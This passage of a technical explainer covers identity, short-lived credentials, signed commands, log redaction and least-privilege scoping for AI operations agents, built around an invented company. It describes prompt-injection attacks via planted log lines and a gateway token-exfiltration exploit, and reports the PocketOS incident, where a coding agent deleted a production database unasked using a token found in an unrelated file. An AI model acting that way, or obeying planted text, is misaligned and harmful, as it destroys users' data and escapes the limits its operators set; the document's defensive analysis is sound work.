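Attestation solves this problem by having the platform that runs a program vouch for it. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for giving programs names and short-lived proof of those names, and SPIRE is software that implements it. NIST lists the pair in its February 2026 concept paper as one way to identify and authenticate agents. SPIRE has a central server that issues identities and a small helper program on each machine. The project calls the helper an agent too, but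 it contains no model. The company would use it as follows:

1. An administrator registers a rule with the SPIRE server. A program may have the name "ops-agent" if it runs on a particular machine, under a particular system account and from an approved software image. The rule contains no secret.

2. The machine proves which machine it is. When it starts, the helper obtains a document about the machine that the cloud provider has signed. The helper sends it to the SPIRE server, which checks the signature. On the company's own hardware, a security chip can provide the proof.

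3. The agent's runtime asks the helper for an identity over a connection that works only within the machine. It presents no password.

4. The helper asks the operating system which program opened the connection, and looks up the program's account and software image. The runtime cannot simply claim to be something else, because the answers come from the operating system.

5. If these details match the rule, the helper gives the runtime a certificate or token with the name "ops-agent", signed by the SPIRE server. Unless the company changes the settings, certificates last an hour and tokens five minutes.

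6. The runtime obtains a replacement through the helper before the old credential expires, so nobody has to renew it by hand.

The company now depends on the cloud provider, the operating system and whoever can edit the rules. An intruder with administrator rights on the agent's machine can pass the checks. So can a model that has just read a planted instruction, because attestation identifies the program, not what it will do. If the agent can run commands, and they run under the same account and from the same image as the runtime, they also match the rule and can collect the credential. The company should run these commands in a separate container, an isolated environment on the machine, that cannot connect to the helper.

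SPIRE can issue a single-use code for machines that have neither a cloud provider nor a suitable chip. Somebody must still deliver this secret to the machine, but a copy is useless once the machine has used the code.

### Token exchange and shrinking authority

The name "ops-agent" identifies the agent but does not allow it to read anything. For permissions, the company can use OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see a user's calendar. An extension called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. The engineer's question at 03:00 would lead to this exchange:

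1. The engineer logs in to the company's chat system and asks why server 12 is slow. The agent's runtime receives a token that represents the engineer's login.
2. The runtime sends the issuer that token together with its own SPIFFE token, and requests permission to read the logs of server 12.
3. The issuer verifies both tokens, checks that this agent may act for the engineer, and confirms that each of them holds the permission.
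4. The issuer returns a new token with the fields in the table above.
5. The log store checks the signature, audience, scope and expiry. It sends the logs and records both names.

The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the engineer. The log would then look the same as if the agent had borrowed the engineer's login, so the company should configure its issuer to refuse impersonation requests.

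Token exchange also works when the agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent. For example, to investigate server 12, the operations agent needs to read its metrics and logs, but the sub-agent that searches the logs needs access only to the logs.

| Who holds the authority | Permissions | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 400 | End of the shift |
| The operations agent, for this question | 2 | 03:15 |
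| The log-searching helper | 1 | 03:05 |

Each grant should be a subset of the one above it and expire no later. If an attacker uses a planted log line to take over the helper at 03:01, the helper can read server 12's logs for four more minutes. It can also report false findings to the operations agent, which could act on them with its own two permissions.

RFC 8693 lets a program request a narrower scope but leaves the decision to the issuer, so a badly configured issuer could return a token with more permissions than the original. A token can also list everyone who passed the authority along, but under the standard, services should use only the current actor for access decisions and treat earlier actors as informational only. The issuer must therefore compare scopes at every exchange. NIST points to two specifications that could help. Rich Authorization Requests describe a permission in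 more detail than a traditional scope can, and Transaction Tokens carry the details of an authorization along a chain of calls, so that authority narrows as each party passes it on.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several principals within one task. If a developer joins the engineer's conversation and asks for the logs of server 20, the runtime must request a token in the developer's name. If the runtime reuses the engineer's token, the developer gets logs they have no right to see, and the agent becomes a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler.

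### Keeping secrets away from the model with a broker

Some systems accept only a fixed password or key. The company's ticket system, where the agent needs to post its suggested repairs, might be one of them. A credential broker lets the company store that key outside the agent. The runtime sends the broker a request without the key. The broker authenticates the runtime, checks that it may use the ticket system, adds the key and forwards the request. Only the reply goes back to the agent.

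In the 02:10 example the model didn't see the credential either, because the runtime attached it. But a runtime usually keeps its keys in a file or its own settings, and a model with a tool for reading files may come across them. A key the model reads becomes part of its working text and may end up in a ticket or log. With a broker in a separate container, the agent's files contain no key.

In a comment to NIST on agents that develop software, Project Navi proposes running the untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program called a runner in separate containers. 1Password is building a broker that ties each credential it issues to a particular agent and to the person who authorized it.

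A broker prevents the agent from copying a key but still lets it use the access the key grants. If the ticket system's key allows deletion, a misled agent can send requests through the broker to delete every ticket, and the broker will attach the key to each one. The company has to limit the agent's operations separately, either in the ticket system or in the broker.

The broker also needs a fixed destination for each key. If the agent could choose the address, a planted instruction might cause it to send a request to an attacker's server, and the broker would deliver the key there. Replies can leak secrets too, for example when a service creates a new key and returns it. Because the broker stores many secrets, intruders have more reason to attack it than to attack any single agent.

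### A stolen credential at 15 minutes and at 90 days

A credential stolen at a random point in its lifetime keeps working for half that lifetime on average, which is seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token and 45 days for a 90-day key.

| | 15-minute token | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use after theft | 15 minutes | 90 days |
| Average use after theft | 7.5 minutes | 45 days |
| Use if the company cancels it after 15 hours | At most 15 minutes | Usually 15 hours |
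| Renewals | 96 a day | About 4 a year |

The 15 hours are the combined detection and response time from Trellix's survey. If a theft is detected and handled in that time, the short lifetime cuts the thief's time with a working credential by a factor of 60. The reduction is far larger if nobody notices the theft.

At one command per second, a script can send 900 commands in fifteen minutes, enough to request the logs of all 40 servers many times over, so a short-lived token still needs a narrow scope. A short lifetime also gives little protection against an intruder who stays on the agent's machine and collects each new token as it arrives.

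Many OAuth services also issue a short-lived access token with a refresh token, which the program uses to get more access tokens. Someone who steals the refresh token may be able to keep doing this for months. When the company estimates how long a thief could have access, it has to use the lifetime of the longest-lived credential that can produce others.

Most tokens and keys are bearer credentials, meaning that whoever presents them gets access. NIST recommends considering tokens that work only for their proper holder, and names one standard for this, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). With DPoP, the program creates a private key, and the issuer ties the token to it. The program then uses the key to sign a statement of where and when it is sending each request. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot produce that signature, but an intruder who controls the program still can.

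### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

In April 2026, an intruder got into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, by using access that an employee had granted to an AI product. Vercel and the AI product's maker both published accounts of the intrusion, which agree on the main route.

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. Users could let its agents act in their other applications, and at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder broke into the company's systems in March 2026. Context.ai stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down the systems that ran the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

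According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to reach the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems. There the intruder decrypted the environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Programs read these settings when they run, and they often include passwords and keys. Vercel told the affected customers to replace any secrets in them.

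Vercel identified a limited group of affected customers, then a small number of additional accounts. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that somebody using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the data for $2 million, but this claim does not prove who did it. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions, which Vercel does not address in its bulletin. Context.ai says only that the intruder "appears to have used" the token. Neither company specifies whether it was an access token or a refresh token, or when the intruder first used it.

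No model misbehaved in either account, but the breach is relevant because the employee had given an AI product a person's authority over a work account. If the permissions had covered only the documents needed for a presentation, the token would probably not have been enough to take over the account. Shutting down an agent also does not revoke its access. Context.ai closed its systems, but that did not cancel tokens that somebody had already copied. Vercel similarly warned its customers that deleting a project does not disable the secrets stored in it, so they should replace the secrets first.

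### Revocation, expired credentials and the 1Password survey

Suppose that at 03:00 the engineer wants to stop the company's agent. Disabling its identity at the issuer prevents new tokens, but existing ones may work for up to 15 more minutes, because the log store verifies a token's signature without checking with the issuer whether the token has been revoked. It could check every time, but that would add a network request and make the log store fail whenever the issuer is down. To stop the agent immediately, the engineer has to shut down the runtime and block the agent at the services. The engineer has to do the same for the log-searching helper, because its token works independently.

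Microsoft advises teams to practise disabling the agent's identity and replacing its credentials before an emergency requires it. A team that has to do this across many services may miss one. NIST's concept paper lists the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across several systems.

Short-lived credentials can also cause outages. If the runtime renews its 15-minute token halfway through, the token may remain valid for only seven and a half minutes after the issuer fails, in the worst case. After that the agent can read nothing, possibly during the same failure that set off the alerts. A 90-day key would probably keep working. The company can run a second issuer or accept a token lifetime of an hour, though the longer lifetime gives a thief more time to use a stolen token. It also needs an alert that does not pass through the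 agent, so the engineer learns when the agent has stopped.

Long-lived credentials also expire, and people forget to renew them. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential. Finding the cause took a long time because the company kept almost no records of non-human accounts. The administrator doesn't explain how the expired credential caused the outage. Still, someone has to remember to renew a credential by hand four times a year, while a fault in a system that renews it automatically every few minutes shows up on the first day.

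The quotation comes from a 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, conducted in late May and early June 2026. Forty per cent of the developers said they let agents keep access to systems and secrets after a task ends. About a quarter said they write credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. Seventy-one per cent of all respondents said their agents can reach sensitive information. Among developers who use agents, 33 per cent reported a breach or security incident at their company involving non-human identities with too many permissions.

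1Password sells software for managing passwords and other secrets, so these findings help its business. The 40% is a share of developers, not of agents, and persistent access to a test server matters less than persistent access to customers' data. The survey is better evidence that persistent access is common than of how much harm it causes.

Respondents also disagreed about who is responsible when an agent does damage, and 5% chose the agent itself. Jason Meller of 1Password would hold responsible the person who authorized the access, regardless of who typed the instructions. This fits the inventory in the company's first setup step if the listed owner also approves the agent's permissions.

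### What NIST has published so far

Most of the parts described here predate operations agents, and NIST wants to show how organisations can combine them. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) took comments on the February concept paper until 2 April. The paper asks, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. It limits the first phase to organisations' own agents and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

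The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to the description of a 10 November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST used some of them in its August post. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These guidelines apply to more than agents. The same month, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration with agents that help develop and deploy software, according to FedScoop.

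*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and investigators should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

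The project is still at an early stage. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE still asks for comments and links to a summary of those already received. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) NIST plans a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory from commercial products. Until then, the invented company can use SPIFFE and OAuth, but it will have to design and test the combination itself.

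## Protecting the command stream and its records

The company's agent now has its own identity and short-lived credentials, so each server can check who is connecting. The company must also protect the messages sent over those connections, and the logs and transcripts that keep copies of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can eavesdrop on, alter, replay or spoof messages between an agent's components.

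### Four links and what an outsider gains at each

In the running example, alerts wait in a queue until the agent collects them, and the engineer types instructions into an operator console. The agent sends commands to the servers, which return metrics and logs. Copies of the instructions and commands go to a log. In this section, the agent can also restart services, because the company has since added that permission to the agent's original 80.

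| Link | Reading | Altering | Replaying | Inventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert queue to agent | Learns which servers are failing | Points the agent at a healthy server | Sends the agent after last night's problem | Chooses which logs the agent reads next |
| Operator console to agent | Learns the engineer's plans, and perhaps a login token | Turns "server 12" into "server 21" | Repeats an instruction that no longer applies | Commands the agent as if they were the engineer |
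| Agent to servers | Collects log contents and any credential sent with a command | Changes the target, or feeds the agent false results | Restarts the shop again | Does anything the agent's scope allows |
| Instructions and commands to the log | Finds all of the above in one place | Hides an intrusion | Buries real events among duplicates | Blames the agent or the engineer |

An outsider can also block messages, and encryption cannot prevent this. If the alert about server 12 never arrives, nobody restarts the shop. The monitoring system can number its alerts and send a short routine message every minute, so that a missing number or a missed routine message triggers a call to the engineer by another route.

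### Encrypted connections and signed commands

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts a connection and lets the receiver detect altered data. Usually only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS the client does too, so the management service on server 12 can verify that "ops-agent" is calling, and the agent's runtime can verify that it has reached the real server 12. The agencies recommend mutual TLS for all calls between agents and from agents to services. The company can use the certificates that SPIRE already issues.

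Mutual TLS protects a message only until the receiving program decrypts it. Someone who controls the alert queue can therefore read and change the alerts in it, even if every connection to the queue uses mutual TLS.

Mutual TLS alone does not ensure non-repudiation, although the agencies expect it to. Non-repudiation means that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. Once the two sides have identified themselves, they protect their messages with keys that both of them know, so server 12 could invent a command and claim that the agent sent it.

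A digital signature solves this problem. The sender signs each message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, even months later. The agencies separately recommend signing authorised commands and checking that messages are intact and fresh. In the example, the console signs the engineer's instructions with the engineer's key, and the runtime signs the agent's commands with its own. The runtime also signs commands that the model requested because of a planted log line, so its signature doesn't show that anyone wanted the command.

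The model should not decide whether a connection needs encryption. The runtime can refuse unencrypted connections, whatever the model requests. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether models disclose credentials in deceptive situations, such as phishing. In one of its two settings, the models leaked sensitive information in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases, and nearly every model leaked most often when the connection was unencrypted.

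### A replayed restart command

A command's signature stays valid in every copy, whereas a recording of encrypted traffic is normally useless to an attacker because each new connection uses new keys. If the agent's commands reach the servers through a relay, an intruder who controls the relay cannot sign new commands but can resend those that have already passed through.

The 02:10 command names its sender ("ops-agent"), its recipient (server 12) and its operation (restart the web shop). It also carries the sequence number 4183 and an expiry time of 02:15, and the signature covers all five fields. After carrying out the command once, the management service receives these copies:

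| What the intruder sends | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| The same command at 02:12 | Sequence number: the service has already used 4183 |
| The same command at 02:12, renumbered 4184 | Signature: it no longer matches the contents |
| The same command at 03:00 | Expiry time: the command was valid only until 02:15 |
| The same command at 02:12, sent to server 20 | Recipient: the command names server 12 |

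The service must save the command's number to disk before it restarts anything. Otherwise, if the service itself restarts at 02:11 and loses the number 4183, a copy of the command sent at 02:12 will pass every check.

OpenClaw had a replay flaw in its connection to Nextcloud Talk, a chat program. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw's Nextcloud Talk webhook replay could trigger duplicate inbound processing* (2026), OpenClaw could accept a correctly signed message again after the replay window had ended or the process had restarted. OSV's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* describes the fix in version 2026.2.25, which keeps a lasting record of messages and checks it before acting on a new one.

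Another flaw, in OpenClaw's connection to the telephone service Twilio, shows why the signature must cover the sequence number. OpenClaw recognised repeated messages by a value outside the signed part. GitLab's *OpenClaw's voice-call Twilio replay dedupe now bound to authenticated webhook identity* (2026) explains that an attacker could get a replayed message past the check by changing only this value.

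These checks can interfere with legitimate work. If the reply to a restart command gets lost, the agent can't determine whether the shop restarted. It should resend the command with the same number, and the service should return the saved result without restarting the shop again. Expiry times also require the servers' clocks to agree. A server whose clock is ten minutes fast would reject every command that is valid for five minutes.

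### Local connections and the stolen gateway token

A program that accepts connections only from its own machine is harder for outsiders to reach. OpenClaw's gateway does this by default on an ordinary installation, but its container images default to an exposed address, according to OpenClaw's security index. A local address identifies the machine that opened a connection, but not the person or program behind it. Malware on that machine and any command the agent runs can connect from the same address. In the January incidents, reverse proxies passed on strangers' requests from that address too.

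GitLab lists a case in which OpenClaw started a local browser-control service without authentication. Sending data to a local address has a similar weakness, because the address doesn't identify the program listening there. GitLab's *message.action forwarding could send Gateway credentials to model-supplied loopback URLs* (July 2026) described how OpenClaw could send the gateway's credentials to a local address chosen by the model.

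A web browser is another way in, because it runs code from every site its user visits. OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) describes an attack that worked even on gateways that listened only locally:

1. The owner logs in to the gateway's control page, and the browser stores the gateway token.
2. The owner clicks a crafted link or visits a malicious site, which opens the control page with an attacker's address in place of the gateway's.
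3. The control page accepts this address without checking it, connects automatically and sends the token.
4. The attacker uses the token to connect to the owner's real gateway, loosens its safety settings and runs commands on the machine.

The local address did not help because the owner's browser opened the outgoing connection. Encryption would not have helped either, because the attacker would still have received the token. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29 by making users confirm any new gateway address. The invented company needs a similar rule for its console, which should send the engineer's token only to addresses the infrastructure team has approved.

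The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), published on 4 February, mentions no confirmed widespread exploitation but advises anyone who visited untrusted sites while using a vulnerable version to replace their tokens.

In version 2026.2.21, OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw that depended on an unencrypted connection. OpenClaw normally ties console access to a particular device, which the owner approves in a step called pairing. The browser can create the device's identity only over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, or on the local machine. One setting allowed logins without this identity. GitLab's *OpenClaw has an opt-in insecure Control UI auth over plaintext HTTP* (2026) records that if the owner turned on this setting and exposed the gateway over unencrypted HTTP, a caller could get privileged access without the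 usual device checks.

The caller still needed a credential, such as one read from the unencrypted traffic. The severity score is only 4.9, which fits a flaw that required the owner to make an insecure choice. OpenClaw's documentation now describes the setting as a local compatibility option that does not relax device checks for remote connections. In its tests before going live, the company can also try to open its console over plain HTTP.

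### Authentic alerts that carry hostile text

Suppose the 02:10 alert includes the shop's last error message, and that message quotes what a visitor typed into the search box. The monitoring system signs the alert, which proves where it came from and that nobody has changed it since. But the visitor's words were already in the alert when it was signed, so the signature protects them too.

*LogJack* (2026), a set of 42 test attacks on agents that read cloud logs, notes that applications typically log the user input that caused an error. Even a failed connection can put text into a log. When a connection closed early, versions of OpenClaw before 2026.2.13 logged some details supplied by the caller without cleaning them or limiting their length. GitLab's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) warns that a caller could therefore, without logging in,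 leave instructions for a model that later read the log.

The company's original read-only agent would not be safe from this. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an attacker who has no credentials and cannot tamper with stored logs, and a model that has no tools. The attacker can still benefit if the model labels an attack harmless or omits it from a summary. In the example, the agent might tell the engineer that a break-in on server 12 was an ordinary memory problem.

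Misleading data can do more damage when the agent can act on it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which crafted requests planted misleading monitoring data and led operations agents to compromise their own systems. A filter that cleaned the data according to its structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance, but it may miss new ones.

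Keeping instructions and data in separate channels helps protect the command stream. The company gives the console and the alert queue different endpoints and credentials, and the runtime accepts orders only from the console. An alert can start an investigation, but the runtime does not accept instructions from it on how to fix anything. Within an alert, the runtime can also separate the fields that the monitoring system generates, such as the server's name and the time, from text that outsiders supply. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system for investigating intrusions that makes a similar division and uses only provider-generated fields to decide where to look next.

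The separation weakens inside the model, where everything becomes one long text. OpenClaw puts markers around outside content and removes strings that some models would read as the start of a system message. Its documentation describes the removal as a fix for one specific bypass, not a replacement for access controls. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking who delegated authority separately from where content came from, and considering both when an agent tries to act.

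### How keys get into logs and transcripts

An ordinary application keeps a secret in a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that an agent's secrets can also end up in conversations, execution traces, messages between agents and outputs that users see. A key that enters any of these may soon spread to several others.

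*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives an example in which a routine command listed the running programs with the full command used to start each one. One of those commands included a key for an AI service. The key became part of the agent's transcript, so every later request sent it to the company that ran the model. The same could happen on server 12 if the agent checks which program is using the memory and another program was started with a database password in its command.

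Debugging messages are a particularly common cause of credential leaks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that contain instructions and code for agents, and found leaks in 520 of them, or 3.1%. Among the leaks caused by careless development, 73.5% came from code that printed credentials while running. In an ordinary program, this output might stay on a developer's screen, but agent frameworks add it to the text the model reads, so anyone who can question the agent may be able to get the credentials. The sample came from one public marketplace, and a company's own tools may leak more or less often.

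### Removing secrets before storage

The company can reduce these leaks before anything reaches the log:

1. Choose the fields to record. The time, sender, requester, operation, server, sequence number and result are usually enough for a command. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* warns developers against logging whole objects, which can contain secrets they overlooked. MITRE's *Restrict Sensitive Data from Logs* gives the example of recording that someone tried to sign in from a particular address, but not the password they used.

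2. Filter free text, such as error messages and tool outputs, before it goes to the model or the log. The filter looks for common key formats and for the exact secrets that the credential broker holds. The broker can make this comparison itself, so that the list of secrets doesn't have to leave it.

3. Test the filter with a dummy key. The team makes a program print the key in an error message, then searches the log, the transcripts, the ticket system and the backups for it.

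4. Restrict who can read the records. The on-call engineer needs the command log, but far fewer people need full transcripts. The log-searching helper needs neither. The company should also record who opens a transcript and delete old ones on a schedule, since any program with access to the files can read them.

Removing a secret can leave the agent unable to do its work. Xia and Park gave four models 200 tasks using transcripts in which a filter had replaced sensitive values with generic labels. Each model completed 2.5% of the tasks, compared with 93.5% to 100% when it saw the original text. Their system replaces each secret with a false value in the same format, and trusted software on the local machine restores the real one when a tool needs it. With these substitutes, the models completed 89.5% to 100%.

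Their system also removed all 852 credentials they had planted in test transcripts, whereas simpler methods missed 23.5%, partly because some keys were split across several places. The transcripts were artificial, and Xia and Park do not claim that their system detects every secret in real use. The table linking false values to real ones also gives the company a new collection of secrets to protect.

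### After a key reaches the log

Deleting the log entry is not enough, because someone may have read it and copies may exist elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that keys removed from 107 original code repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies. The company should treat the key as stolen:

1. Stop the program or command that prints the key. Otherwise the replacement will end up in the same log.
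2. Rotate the key and confirm that the old one no longer works. If step 1 will take hours and the key is powerful, cancel the old key immediately and accept the outage.
3. Check the records of the service that the key opened for any use between the time the key entered the log and the time it stopped working.
4. Remove the key from the log, the transcripts, the tickets and the agent's memory, keeping a note of when and where it appeared.

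A 15-minute token will often expire before anyone notices it in a log, so the company can skip the second step. It must still stop the program that prints the tokens, or each new one will end up in the log too. A 90-day key needs all four steps.

### What investigators still need

A filter that removes too much can make an incident impossible to explain. If it deletes the log text that the agent read at 02:10, nobody can tell whether the agent restarted the shop because memory had run out or because it followed an instruction a visitor had written. OpenClaw's documentation says incident reports should include what the attacker sent and what the agent did. The hostile text is evidence, so the filter should remove the key and leave the words around it.

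Investigators can often trace activity without seeing the secret used. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, says applications should not log credentials and should log session tokens only in hashed form. A hash is a short value computed from an input, and the same input always produces the same hash. If one token appears on server 12 at 02:40 and on server 30 at 03:10, the matching hashes link the two events without revealing the token. Hashing protects long random tokens, but an attacker could recover a short password by hashing millions of guesses.

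*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends logging identifiers, hashes and labels, with pointers to the full content, mainly because storing everything in the log is expensive. This arrangement also suits a company worried about secrets. Its engineers can search a compact command log every day, while the filtered transcripts, which are hard to replace, stay encrypted in a separate store that two people must open together.

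The company then has to decide how long to keep the transcripts. A week may be too short, even though Trellix estimates 15 hours for detection and response. Context.ai stopped an intrusion in March and learned only in April that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. Ninety days would cover such a delay. Any key the filter missed would remain in the store during that time. Customers' names and addresses are a stronger reason than keys to delete transcripts early, because the company can replace a key once somebody finds it but cannot replace those details.

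## Deciding which permissions the agent needs

The invented company can now verify that a command came from its agent and wasn't changed in transit. But the servers will still carry out a properly signed command to delete a volume if the agent's scope allows it. So far the company has chosen permissions by cautious guesswork, starting with metrics and logs and adding restarts later. It has to start from the agent's work to decide which of the 400 permissions belong in the scope.

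### From a list of tasks to a list of permissions

1. List the tasks. The team sorts last month's 1,500 alerts by what solved them. "Keep the servers healthy" is too vague for the list, because it would justify almost any permission.

2. Turn each task into operations on named resources. The resource has to be as exact as the operation. Clearing temporary files on server 12 should mean deleting files in particular temporary directories, since a permission to delete files anywhere would include the shop's database.

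3. Remove what no task needs. If three of the 1,500 alerts required a configuration change, the engineer can keep making those changes by hand. Otherwise the agent would hold 40 permanent permissions for the sake of three uses a month.

4. Check whether the remaining permissions are dangerous in combination.

5. Find out what each credential really permits, because the written scope has no effect on a credential that allows more.

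Suppose nearly all the company's alerts fall into four kinds:

| Task | Operations on the affected server |
|---|---|
| Revive a stopped service | Read metrics, read logs, restart services |
| Diagnose a slow server | Read metrics, read logs, restart services |
| Free space on a full disk | Read metrics, read logs, clear temporary files |
| Dismiss a false alarm | Read metrics, read logs |

These tasks require four of the ten operations. Across 40 servers, that is 160 of the 400 possible permissions. The agent does not need the other 240, which include deleting volumes and reading secrets.

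### One role for all servers or a scope for each alert

A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator can assign as a unit. The company could create a role called "alert handler" with all 160 permissions and let the agent hold it permanently. It could instead give the agent a separate scope for each alert, covering the four operations on the server that raised it, or 1% of the 400 permissions. Handling the 02:10 alert required only three permissions, but when it arrived nobody knew whether the cause was memory or a full disk.

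| | Standing role | Scope for each alert |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions held at once | 160 | 4 |
| Servers that a planted log line on server 12 could affect | 40 | 1 |
| Permission-hours a day, at 15 minutes per alert | 3,840 | 50 |

The last row multiplies the number of permissions by the time the agent holds them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a similar measure that also weights each operation by its power. In the paper's illustration, reading counts 1, writing 3, and changing settings or other people's access 9. By these weights, the company's standing role has about 19% of the total power instead of 40%, because the team has already removed the most powerful operations. The weights ignore confidentiality, so reading a password counts the same as reading a memory figure. The paper accounts for sensitive data separately.

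Giving each alert its own scope takes more work. Something has to issue a scope 50 times a night, and it must take the server's name from a field that the monitoring system generates, never from text a visitor could have written. The scope will also sometimes be too narrow. If the shop on server 12 is slow because of a database on server 30, the agent can't check that database without asking for more access.

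Separate scopes are also hard to review. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a minimal set of tools for every task would be too fine-grained to reuse or check. The company can combine the two approaches by having the infrastructure team review one role of 160 permissions and giving the agent four of them at a time.

### The PocketOS deletion

Neither scope protects the company if the agent can reach another credential that allows more. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account the next day:

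1. An agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It came across a credential that did not match.

2. The agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

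3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.

4. It sent a single deletion command with the token to Railway's programming interface (API). Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which contained the live data of PocketOS's customers. Crane put the time at nine seconds.

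5. The backups that Railway kept with the volume disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

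Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports for ABC News that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said Railway had restored it within 30 minutes of the two of them getting in touch. By then PocketOS's customers had been without the data for more than a day.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, in addition to the backups that customers configure. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel, whereas Crane had believed they were gone.

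Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person deleted in the control panel, so the person could change their mind. But the older API endpoint that the agent used erased volumes immediately. Within a week, Railway extended the delay to the API, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, so Abdelwahab is a little too confident in writing that the same thing can't happen again. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday, the volume can no longer be recovered this way at 18:00 on Sunday, before most offices open. The delay also doesn't help if an agent logs in to the database and deletes records without deleting the volume.

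### The errors of the agent, Railway and PocketOS

The agent took a destructive step nobody had requested, used a credential nobody had given it for the task, and did not check what the volume contained. When Crane questioned the agent, it admitted to guessing that the deletion would affect only staging, and he published its explanation. Because the model wrote that explanation after the event, it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The session log is better evidence, and Crane later went through it on screen for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*.

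The agent also quoted a rule in its instructions against destructive "git commands". Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a volume at a hosting company. Better wording might have helped, but Crane was right that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

Crane wrote that Railway customers could not restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab says they could already limit one to a single workspace, project or environment within a project, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make these options obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

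A token limited to staging would have stopped this deletion. But PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to its live services, it would have needed a token for production. Abdelwahab doesn't describe an environment-limited token that allows only domain changes, so a token limited to production might still have let the agent delete the same volume. Crane's complaint seems valid on this point. Railway was also responsible for erasing volumes immediately through one route and after 48 hours through another.

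PocketOS left a powerful token in a file that its agent could read and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, but nobody at PocketOS had found out. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, PocketOS also had not set up the agent to require human approval before destructive commands. The commentary wrongly calls the deletion command unauthenticated; Railway authenticated the token correctly, but the token's authority was far too broad.

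In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, calls the incident an access control failure. That fairly describes why the damage was possible, but the agent still made a poor decision, since a careful engineer with the same token would have asked first.

### What a credential really permits

PocketOS could have discovered the problem by creating an empty volume and trying to delete it with the domain token. The invented company should do something similar for every credential its agent can reach, whether or not anyone meant the agent to have it:

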